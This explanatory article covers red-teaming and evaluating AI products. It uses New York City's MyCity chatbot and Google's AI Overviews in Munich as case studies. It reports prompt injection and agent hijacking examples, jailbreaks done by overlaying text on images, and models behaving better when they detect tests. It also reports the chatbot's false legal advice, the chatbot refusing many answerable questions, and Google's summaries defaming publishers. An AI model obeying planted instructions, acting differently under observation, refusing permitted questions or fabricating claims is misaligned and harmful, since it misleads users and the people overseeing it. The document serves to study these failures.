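# Harmful, unethical and incorrect outputs from AI models that were not properly tested, and the security and business risks they create

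## Why untested models fail, and what red teams look for

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer customers, summarise documents and write software, and some now let a model send email or change files on a user's behalf. The output is sometimes false, abusive or dangerous, and a stranger can sometimes make a model give away data or act against its user. The people who build and run these systems look for such faults through evaluation, which is any planned test of a model or product with a stated way of scoring the results. A red team is a group of people or programs that evaluates a system by trying to make it fail, so that someone can fix the faults.

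The developer that trains a model and the deployer that offers it to customers or staff can both do this testing. When they are different companies, each can easily assume the other has done it.

### How a language model produces text

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first, the model's predictions of the next word are close to random. The training software repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. When someone types a question into the trained model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. "Right", "around" and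 "back" could all complete the example sentence, so the software usually chooses partly at random, and the same question can produce different answers.

No programmer in this process writes down what the model should reply to a customer who wants a refund. Developers shape its behaviour in a second stage of training by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Refusals of dangerous requests come largely from this stage. But a refusal learned from examples is only a tendency, and the model may not refuse a request that looks unlike those examples. Developers also cannot find these gaps by reading the model's parameters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how the models do most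 of what they do. At the time, its tracing method took a few hours of human work on a prompt of only tens of words.

Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku helps explain one common fault, fabrication, in which a model states something false as if it were fact. Many people call this hallucination. In basic training, a model always has to guess the next word, so it must learn separately to decline. The researchers found a pathway that by default makes the model say it lacks the information, and a group of internal features that switches this pathway off when the question names something familiar. The model answered questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without interference when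 the model has learned a name in training but little else about the person, and nobody has a list of those names.

The practical way to find out what a model does is to run it, but no one can run it on every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word sequences. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than anyone could test. The same request can also get different answers, even after an operator turns off the model's deliberate randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 such runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which gave 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because a server handles requests in groups, and the size of the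 group changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes how the results are rounded. The researchers rewrote that arithmetic and got 1,000 identical answers, though the model ran more slowly.

### The model and the product

People usually use AI models through products. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. A deployer who builds such a product can add standing instructions that set the model's tone and limits, which users do not normally see. Retrieval fetches documents, such as a returns policy, for the model to base its answer on. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages, and a model that can do such things is called an agent. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output, whether a developer trains it into the model or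 a deployer adds it to the product.

Every one of these parts can change the result of a test. Retrieval, for example, can make a model less safe even when the documents are trusted. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B is a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. It gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with retrieval. Most of the eleven models became markedly less safe, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results hardly changed.

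Harmful documents explain little of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained harmful answers, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came from sets that the automated judges had rated safe. In one case, a model turned a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers plain questions, and that an instruction to summarise documents is different enough for the training not to work.

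*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) narrows the finding with a more tightly controlled experiment, in which the researchers chose the documents given to five open-weight models. Random harmless documents produced the fewest unsafe answers, so extra text alone does not explain the problem. Documents that contained the harmful answer produced the most, while documents on the same topic without the answer raised the rate for some models but not others. The models' ranking also changed: a Qwen model was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A deployer who chose it over the two lower-ranked models because of a test without retrieval would have picked the least safe of the five for that job. Both studies used models that are now old or small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the reason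 to test a model in the setup where it will be used does not depend on them.

A red team that attacks only the model may also report vulnerabilities that the product does not have. An and colleagues found that attack prompts which worked on a model by itself failed once the model had documents to work from. Testing only the model would also miss vulnerabilities in the product's other software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's own red team, describes a video-processing service that ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a crafted video file and possibly reach the service's internal resources.

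### Four ways to lack an evaluation

A system is unevaluated for a particular failure if nobody tested for that failure, in the form people use, before they started using it. The definition is narrow because developers may have tested the system only for other failures, in a different form, or after people started using it.

In the simplest case, nobody did any testing. A small deployer might take a well-known developer's model, add a page of instructions and open it to the public.

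Testers can also miss a failure because they focus on others. A bank's chatbot might pass hundreds of tests for insults without ever being asked about overdraft fees. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six published exercises and found that some participants with limited time kept returning to the risks where harmful output was easy to get, so the harder ones may have gone untested.

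A test can also miss failures because it covered an earlier version of the model, or the model without the product around it. Developers keep training models and changing what they connect to after release, and each change alters the chance of harmful output. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, therefore recommends a new exercise after every major development. Good behaviour does sometimes carry over to new conditions. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the models' refusals held up surprisingly well, even though their later training had been only in English.

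A firm may also find a fault during testing and release the product anyway. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip fixing faults because they are eager to deploy. Such a product has been tested, but its users are no better protected than those of an untested one, and more testing would not have helped them.

These four situations can look the same from outside. Developers and deployers often keep their red-team findings to themselves, according to Ofcom, and some developers forbid outside testing, so a researcher who tries it risks a suspended account or legal action. The organisers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. A lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that no test took place. Showing that a model was not tested before release requires firmer evidence, such as an admission by the company,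 an official finding, or a dated record showing that the tests came later. Without such evidence, an outsider can only infer what happened. If an ordinary question triggers a fault nearly every time, for example, one can infer that the firm either ran no adequate test or ignored the result, but cannot tell which.

### The failures red teams look for

The term "red team" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using it for a group that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI companies took it from them. Their red teams look for faults of very different kinds.

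| Failure | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | A library's chatbot gives opening hours for a branch that does not exist. |
| Illegal or dangerous advice | A cooking assistant recommends leaving cooked rice on the counter for three days. |
| Abusive content | A shop's assistant answers a complaint with an insult. |
| Biased treatment | An image generator draws every boss as a man and every secretary as a woman. |
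| Flattery that harms users | A writing coach praises a half-finished job application, and the applicant sends it. |
| Data leak | A support bot puts another customer's order number in its reply. |
| Prompt injection | A job applicant hides the words "approve this CV" in a file that a model will screen. |
| Insecure code | A coding assistant writes a login page that stores passwords as plain text. |
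| Action beyond what the user authorised | An agent that was supposed to draft an invitation sends it to the whole company. |

Some failures show up in a single reply, but bias usually shows up only across many, since one picture of a male boss proves nothing. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. With flattery and abuse, the difficulty is deciding where they begin, and a team that never thought of flattery as a fault would not score it as one. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with practitioners and observations of three public exercises, and treats the question of who gets to define a failure as central to the method.

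In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user writes an input that makes the model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the flaw persists. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model predicts each token from a single stream of text, so planted instructions arrive in the same form as the user's. He thinks developers may never fully fix this, and advises them to limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds. The advice matters most for agents, because an injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task (agent hijacking) can affect anything the agent has access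 to.

Failures also differ in who triggers them. Ofcom distinguishes between ordinary use, deliberate misuse, and attempts to evade filters with misspellings or code words. In ordinary use, an innocent request for health tips might bring up content that promotes eating disorders. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it than when an attacker extracts it, and they criticize most research for assuming an attacker.

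### How a red-team exercise runs

Ofcom divides an exercise into four steps:

1. Put together the team and set its objectives.
2. Write attack prompts and enter them into the model.
3. Analyse the outputs to see which attacks produced harm.
4. Act on the findings, and possibly publish them.

The regulator illustrates this with an invented social media service, popular with children, that wants to add a chatbot and worries about eating-disorder content. The service brings in a child safety specialist and asks the model's developer what earlier tests found. The team invents several users, including a child who comes across such material by accident and a child who already has an eating disorder and searches for it. The testers write prompts by hand and use a language model to expand them into 10,000 variants. Automated classifiers sort the replies, and the team calculates the attack success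 rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted under a stated scoring rule. The team finds that the model is more vulnerable with images than with text, and that role-play prompts work especially well. The service adds filters against both and delays the launch until they are in place.

Ofcom puts the labour for a red-team exercise at 143 working days for twelve people, excluding the cost of any repairs. OpenAI's exercise for GPT-4 used 50 outside experts, who each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. A deployer with a narrow product can run a useful exercise with much less work, since one person can test a handful of risks by hand.

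Red teams are free to invent their own attacks, so attack success rates from different exercises are hard to compare. To compare models, testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that every model receives in the same form. But a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, which is why Microsoft's team insists that red teaming and benchmarking are separate jobs.

That team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and drew eight lessons from them. The first is to start with the harm a product could do where people will use it, then work back to possible attacks. A model that poses a minor risk when it helps with creative writing poses a serious one when it summarises patient records. Crude attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. For example, one model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in typed text, but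 often complied when the team laid the same words over an image. Attacks also work best against the whole system, which has old security flaws as well as new ones such as prompt injection.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation to test more widely and to estimate how often a failure recurs, but rely on people for judgements that software makes badly. When they tested how a chatbot responds to users in distress, they worked with experts in psychology and medicine to define a risky reply. They also found that harms of this kind are widespread and hard to measure, because one bad reply to a prompt does not show how likely another is. Their last lesson is that the work never finishes, since repeated rounds of attack and repair can make a system harder to break but not unbreakable.

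This is a company's account of its own products. It is good evidence that such faults exist in commercial products, but it gives five chosen case studies instead of failure rates, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. The red team was responsible only for finding the faults, and other staff had to fix them.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that a tester draws n conversations at random from the kind that real users hold, and the product passes every one. Let p be the share of all such conversations in which it would fail. A single conversation then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only one time in twenty:

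(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1% (0.99% exactly). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate into an expected number of incidents by multiplying it by the number of queries. A 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean tests cannot rule out 1,000. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 conversations would take 300,000 clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds that testing can miss failures that appear in use even when the test questions perfectly resemble the real ones, because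 a deployed product receives so many more questions.

Small tests are still useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that they provide strong evidence about common faults but almost no evidence about very rare ones. By the zero-failure bound, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 tests. If a product fails that often in public, an afternoon of testing would probably have revealed the fault.

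The bound also rests on assumptions that real tests often break. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. The scoring has to detect the failure, and the test questions have to resemble what users will ask. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and if a model behaves better under test, its results would understate how often it fails in real use.

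The calculation gives no assurance against an attacker, because p is an average over ordinary conversations and an attacker does not pick conversations at random. Imagine a phrase that always makes a product reveal confidential data and appears in one ordinary conversation in a million. A random sample of 300 conversations would miss it 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who knows the phrase would succeed on the first try. Blocking that phrase would not be enough because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

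Searching for a system's weak spot, as a red team does, can provide more evidence than testing it with random prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. In the example, an attack campaign would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. Surviving that campaign once provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random prompts would for a fault that occurs once in a thousand. The gain comes from the difference between the two rates. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often cannot distinguish them, even if its success rate is high.

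## New York City's business chatbot: official advice to break the law

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Its answers to several common questions contradicted the law, often enough that a few hours of testing would probably have caught the errors. The city kept it online until early 2026.

Mayor Eric Adams announced the bot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a web portal for city services, though the city's auditors later put the launch in September. The NYC Mayor's Office's press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on following regulations and avoiding fines. In the release, the city called the bot a pilot and conceded that AI can give inaccurate results.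 The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service with a model from OpenAI. At the launch, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams warned that an AI that searches the whole internet will pick up misinformation. He said the city's bot would draw only on pages the city knew to be right, so users would get "accurate and correct information".

### Four answers and the law

Five months later, reporters tested the bot with questions a landlord or shopkeeper might ask. The Markup, a nonprofit outlet, published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* on 29 March 2024 with the local newsrooms THE CITY and Documented. The article described answers that would have led owners to break housing, labour and consumer law. A week later, Shibu (2024) reported in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* that the bot also got the minimum wage wrong.

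| Question | The bot's answer | The rule in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |
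| May a store refuse cash? | Yes | No, not since 19 November 2020 |

These rules were not obscure. The ban on turning away tenants because of where their rent money comes from dates from 2008, and Quartz found it on the city's website. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, tried the bot after hearing about the reporters' results and found more errors, including an answer that a landlord may lock out a tenant. Landlords may not lock out a tenant who has lived in a home for 30 days. The reporters found similar errors in the bot's answers in other languages.

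The answers also varied. The bot once gave a Markup reporter the correct answer on vouchers, and it did the same for Quartz. But when ten Markup staff members each asked the same voucher question, it wrongly answered "no" to all of them.

### How official pages can lead to a false answer

The bot used retrieval, in which software typically searches a store of passages for the ones closest to the user's question and passes them to the model. Adams's argument applied only to this search. Restricting the sources controls what the model reads, but the model can still write something that none of them supports.

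The chatbot's answer about tips, which Wilkins quotes at length in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, shows this happening. The bot correctly reported, from city information on payroll, that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer. It then concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". The rule it had cited is about reporting tips and does not cover who may keep them. The search had apparently found a passage that mentioned tips but was about a different subject, and the model supplied its own conclusion.

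Other errors could have started earlier in the process. If the passage that answers a question is missing from the store, or the search ranks it too low, the model has to rely on its training. No federal law requires private businesses to accept cash, so training text about the United States in general would suggest the wrong answer for New York. The minimum wage error looks like outdated information, since $15 was correct until the end of 2023. An outsider cannot tell from the answers alone which of these failures occurred, but the city could have found out by checking which passages the software had retrieved.

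A city can avoid the problem by having staff write the answers in advance. New York's youth department has run a chatbot with preset answers since 2020, and City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reports that it handles an average of 2,100 requests a day. The MyCity bot received about that many questions in two months of 2025. Preset answers only cover questions that staff have foreseen, but a lawyer can check them all.

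### What the city tested

The city did some testing before launch. When the business site launched, the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, said that "we used the business community to make sure that it was right". One member of the mayor's small business commission mentioned taking part in usability testing. Such testing usually shows whether people can navigate a site, but business owners may not realize that a clear, quick answer is false.

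The best evidence on accuracy testing is the 2025 audit report on MyCity by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor. The technology office told the auditors that it already did red teaming, and gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often the office ran tests. So the bot had some testing, but probably not for false legal advice, although the office may also have found the errors and launched it anyway.

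The people involved seem to have put speed first. At a panel in March 2024, Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the bot, recalled that the city's small business department wanted to work through concerns but "not as a means to slow things down". The department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, told the same panel that a government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports both remarks from a recording.

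### A test with known answers

The city enforces many of the rules that the bot got wrong, so it had people who knew the correct answers. They could have written a question-and-known-answer test, which compares a system's replies with answers that experts have settled beforehand. For this bot it might have run as follows:

1. Lawyers from the relevant agencies write 20 questions on the topics the city advertised. For each, they record the correct answer, the law behind it and the statements that would count as wrong.
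2. A tester puts each question to the public version of the bot in three wordings, including one with poor spelling, and repeats each wording ten times in new conversations. That gives 600 answers.
3. The tester marks each answer as correct, wrong or missing. An answer that only sends the user to an official page counts as missing.
4. The bot passes if no answer is wrong and at least 540 of the 600 are correct.
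5. The team repeats the test whenever the model, its instructions, the documents or the law changes, and adds new questions that the people doing the repairs have not seen.

Marking the answers would take ten hours at a minute each. Requiring 540 correct answers stops a bot from passing by declining every question. A model that varies its replies might never satisfy the ban on wrong answers. In that case, the city could give preset answers to the questions the bot failed, or not offer the bot for legal questions.

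The ten Markup staff members in effect ran a small part of this test. Let w be the chance that the bot answers the voucher question wrongly. Ten independent attempts all come out wrong with probability w¹⁰, and

w¹⁰ = 0.05 gives w ≈ 0.74

A bot that was wrong less than 74% of the time would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of giving ten wrong answers in a row. The bot may have behaved differently in October 2023, and the correct answers that other people received suggest that its error rate varied. But even if it had been wrong only a quarter of the time, ten attempts would have had a 94% chance of exposing the error.

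A test like this covers only the questions on the list, so passing it would not show that the bot was right about everything else in 2,000 web pages. But the test would very likely have kept the bot from launching with these errors, since tips, wages, cash and vouchers are obvious subjects for such a list.

### Improving the bot through public use

The city's main defence was that a pilot improves through public use. Adams said on 2 April 2024, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the online map service MapQuest in its early days. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible".

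Adams had a point about rare faults. Users ask more questions than any test team can, and stranger ones. Few testers would think to ask whether a restaurant may serve cheese that a rat has bitten. (The bot's answer was yes, after an assessment of the damage and with a word to the customers.)

But the voucher error was common, and users can only help to fix errors that they notice. A driver with a bad map finds out when the road isn't there, but a shopkeeper who asks whether she can refuse cash usually doesn't know the law, and may learn that the answer was false only when she is fined. Some owners did notice errors, and one told Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars. Yet after five months of public use, the reporters still found the errors.

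Most users also gave the city no feedback. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred 71%, the share of ratings that were negative. That figure could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and neither figure measures how many answers were false.

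The period after March 2024 is a better test of the city's argument, because by then the city had a published list of errors to fix. Adams said he had passed the whole story to the team. Within days the city added stronger warnings to the page, including one against using the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. On 3 April the bot told Offenhartz that an employer may fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. Two days later, Shibu found that some of the published errors were gone, but the bot still answered that stores could refuse cash.

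That summer the city replaced the original model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and added controls to turn away questions outside the bot's scope. But at a City Council hearing on 30 September 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people looking for basic information on permits had received inaccurate answers as recently as the week before. Fraser responded by describing the upgrade, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). He also said his staff had reviewed every instance in which someone asked one of the questions in the news reports, and had found few problems beyond the reported cases.

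By 2025 the auditors' examples of problems were mostly refusals and inconsistent replies, so the bot had probably become less likely to recommend something illegal. Part of that improvement came from answering fewer questions. In a sample of 48 questions that the bot should have answered, it failed to answer 23. When the auditors asked about a restaurant's rubbish, the bot replied that it only knew about city government topics, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

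In its reply to the New York City Comptroller, the office called the examples isolated and put the bot's accuracy at 95% to 99%. The auditors found that the office had calculated accuracy as a share of the prompts it had recorded, rather than of the larger number users had asked. With all the questions included, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office's weekly report for that month also listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had found them easily. The auditors recommended structured red teaming, but the office rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this. Two years after launch, the office had no plans to take the bot out of beta testing.

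Public use led to repairs, but mainly after journalists had done the testing that the city should have done. A list of 20 questions could have caught the errors sooner, and business owners bore the risk during the delay.

### The cost and the shutdown

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" at a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap and said that it was costing "around half a million dollars". The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Details "Adams Budget Crisis"* (2026) dates the press conference to 28 January. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) also gives an earlier figure of nearly $600,000, which covered only building the bot's foundations. Mamdani did not say what period or work his own figure covered. The two figures may describe much the same money, so adding them could count it twice. The cost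 of running and repairing the bot is unknown. The audit's figure of more than $100 million is for the whole MyCity programme, most of which had nothing to do with the chatbot.

Nobody has measured how much harm, if any, the advice caused. The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had followed it, and a worker who lost tips or a tenant turned away by a landlord would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

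When Mamdani announced his decision, his office had no date for the shutdown. The bot was offline by 4 February 2026, and a notice on its page said the beta test had ended. In October the city proposed a rule for companies that use automated customer service. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the companies would have to offer customers a human to talk to, and their systems would have to avoid giving incorrect information.

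## Google's AI Overviews: false accusations against two publishers

A false AI answer can harm people who never used the product, as well as its users. In January 2026, a summary in Google's search engine mixed up a Munich publisher's shop with unrelated firms and described the shop as a known scam. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, so it did not have to consider how well Google had tested the feature.

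### An answer about the wrong company

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from the pages a search has found. They appear above the usual list of links, and small icons in the text open the pages Google cites as sources.

The first publisher has twelve imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary, publishes mostly on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

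On 20 January, someone searched for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete offered the word after the name, so the searcher may not have suspected the shop of anything. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) translates the start of the summary as "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The summary also accused the business of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing its name to make itself hard to trace. It advised readers not to pay. A search on 26 January produced a different summary that repeated the mistake and added a claim that people received surprise bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many could not remember.

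Both summaries cited a law firm's warning as their first source, but it did not mention either publisher. One of the companies they mixed in had a name similar to Verlagshaus24, also combining a German word for a publisher with the number 24. The court did not investigate the technical cause, but these details suggest one. Including the word "scam" in a search favours pages that warn about scams, and a similar name can make such a page look relevant. The model would then have had to write about Verlagshaus24 from a page about another company.

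The same kind of error had already led to a lawsuit in the US. *Defamation in the AI Era*, an overview of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a Microsoft Bing summary that merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The educator sued in July 2023, two and a half years before the Munich searches. The court sent the case to arbitration in 2024, so there may never be a public ruling.

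Some of the Munich accusations had slight factual support. Google cited customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court replied that reviews by unknown users do not prove that the complaints are true, and that none described customers who had subscribed without knowing it. Because the accusations were damaging, Google had to prove the factual ones. It could not, so the court treated them as untrue for the purposes of the case. To rebut the alleged link to the other firms, the publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed. According to PPC Land, the statement came from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers.

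### The complaint

On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, with a copy by email. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February, a new search still produced a text with similar main points. Google next replied on 24 February, asking for more information.

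The accusations later disappeared, and newer summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher's business with the dubious one. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that an order was no longer needed. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

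### Whose statement was it?

German law calls a person whose own statement infringes someone's rights a direct interferer, and a person who only helps spread someone else's statement an indirect interferer. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, who have to act only after they are notified of an obvious infringement. The case therefore depended on whether the summary was Google's own statement or a display of what other websites had published.

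The court first noted that the summary, unlike a list of links, answered the question. It opened with "Yes", arranged its material under its own headings and gave advice. The content mattered even more, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequent name changes. Those claims first appeared in the summary. Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms, and the court held it responsible for what the summary said.

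Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018, that court had decided that a search engine need not check pages before it lists them. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search, and that a search company usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can search with links alone and Google can check a summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it came from.

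The other ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. It made search companies responsible in principle for the words they suggest, but normally only once they know of a possible infringement. The Munich court considered that a summary goes well beyond a suggested search term because it supplies an answer.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that store other people's content. Google could not use this protection either, because the content was its own. The court also worried that requiring Google to act only on obvious violations would leave the publishers with no effective claim against anyone if the falsehood took some investigation to establish. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations.

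The judges thought it possible that a duty to check a summary arises only after someone complains. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. The judgment therefore does not require Google to check every summary before it appears. But the judges rejected the idea that, after a complaint, Google can limit itself to errors that are obvious at first sight.

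### Why users' caution did not help Google

At the hearing, Google argued that people know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court responded with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the correction appears inside. The AI summary also made sense by itself, and its text contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

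There is also evidence that checking the links would often not help. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis of AI Overviews by the startup Oumi for the New York Times. The answers were correct 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. On those figures, about half of all answers were correct but unsupported by their linked pages (0.56 × 0.91 ≈ 0.51), so a careful reader who followed the links could not tell them from invented ones.

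A warning did help the developer in a US case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement when a journalist asked it to summarise a lawsuit. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. According to Quinn Emanuel, the judge relied on both the general warnings in OpenAI's terms and the circumstances: ChatGPT had told the journalist that it could not open the document, and the journalist knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had the real lawsuit at hand and worked out within about ninety minutes that the answer was false.

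Someone who looks up an unfamiliar shop has none of those advantages. The two courts also applied different law, but the facts alone suggest that a warning protects a company best when it appears with the doubtful answer and the reader has reason to take it seriously. A general notice that AI can make mistakes protects it much less. Even a visible notice might not protect a company against an order like the one in Munich, because the court held that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it.

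### The order and the appeal

The order forbids Google to repeat the listed accusations and is not limited to Germany. For each breach, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the company's managers. It has not fined Google for the original summaries, and the publishers did not ask for damages in this case. Google must pay 80% of the court fees.

The publishers lost on two points. The court did not prohibit the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The court also rejected their objection to a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. It found that neither summary contained this statement and treated it as a conclusion readers might draw. That finding is hard to follow, since the 20 January text,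 as reproduced in the judgment, ends with a nearly identical statement about "a known scam".

This is an interim ruling by a lower court. Google said on 12 June that it planned to appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*). It called the errors "specific and narrow" and maintained that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. It is unclear whether Google has filed the appeal.

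Other German courts have not settled the matter. On 1 June, in LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company failed to stop AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The Berlin judges held that the search company did not control what the summaries contained and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's content. This conflicts with the Munich court's view of the technology. But the trademark claim depended on whether the search company had used the brands in its own commercial communication, not on who had made a false accusation. The facts also differed, because the linked websites did compare the perfumes. PPC Land notes that a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed that case because the summary was not false.

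### A test for mixed-up names

An average accuracy score could easily miss this fault. A summary feature might answer 91% of general questions correctly and still confuse most small firms with similarly named ones. A better test would look for the confusion directly:

1. The testers collect 100 reputable businesses whose names resemble those of firms in published scam warnings. They add 100 firms that the warnings really describe.
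2. They search for each name with the words that autocomplete offers, such as "scam" or "complaints", and repeat each search on several days.
3. For every damaging statement in a summary, a person opens the linked page and records whether it names that business and supports the statement.
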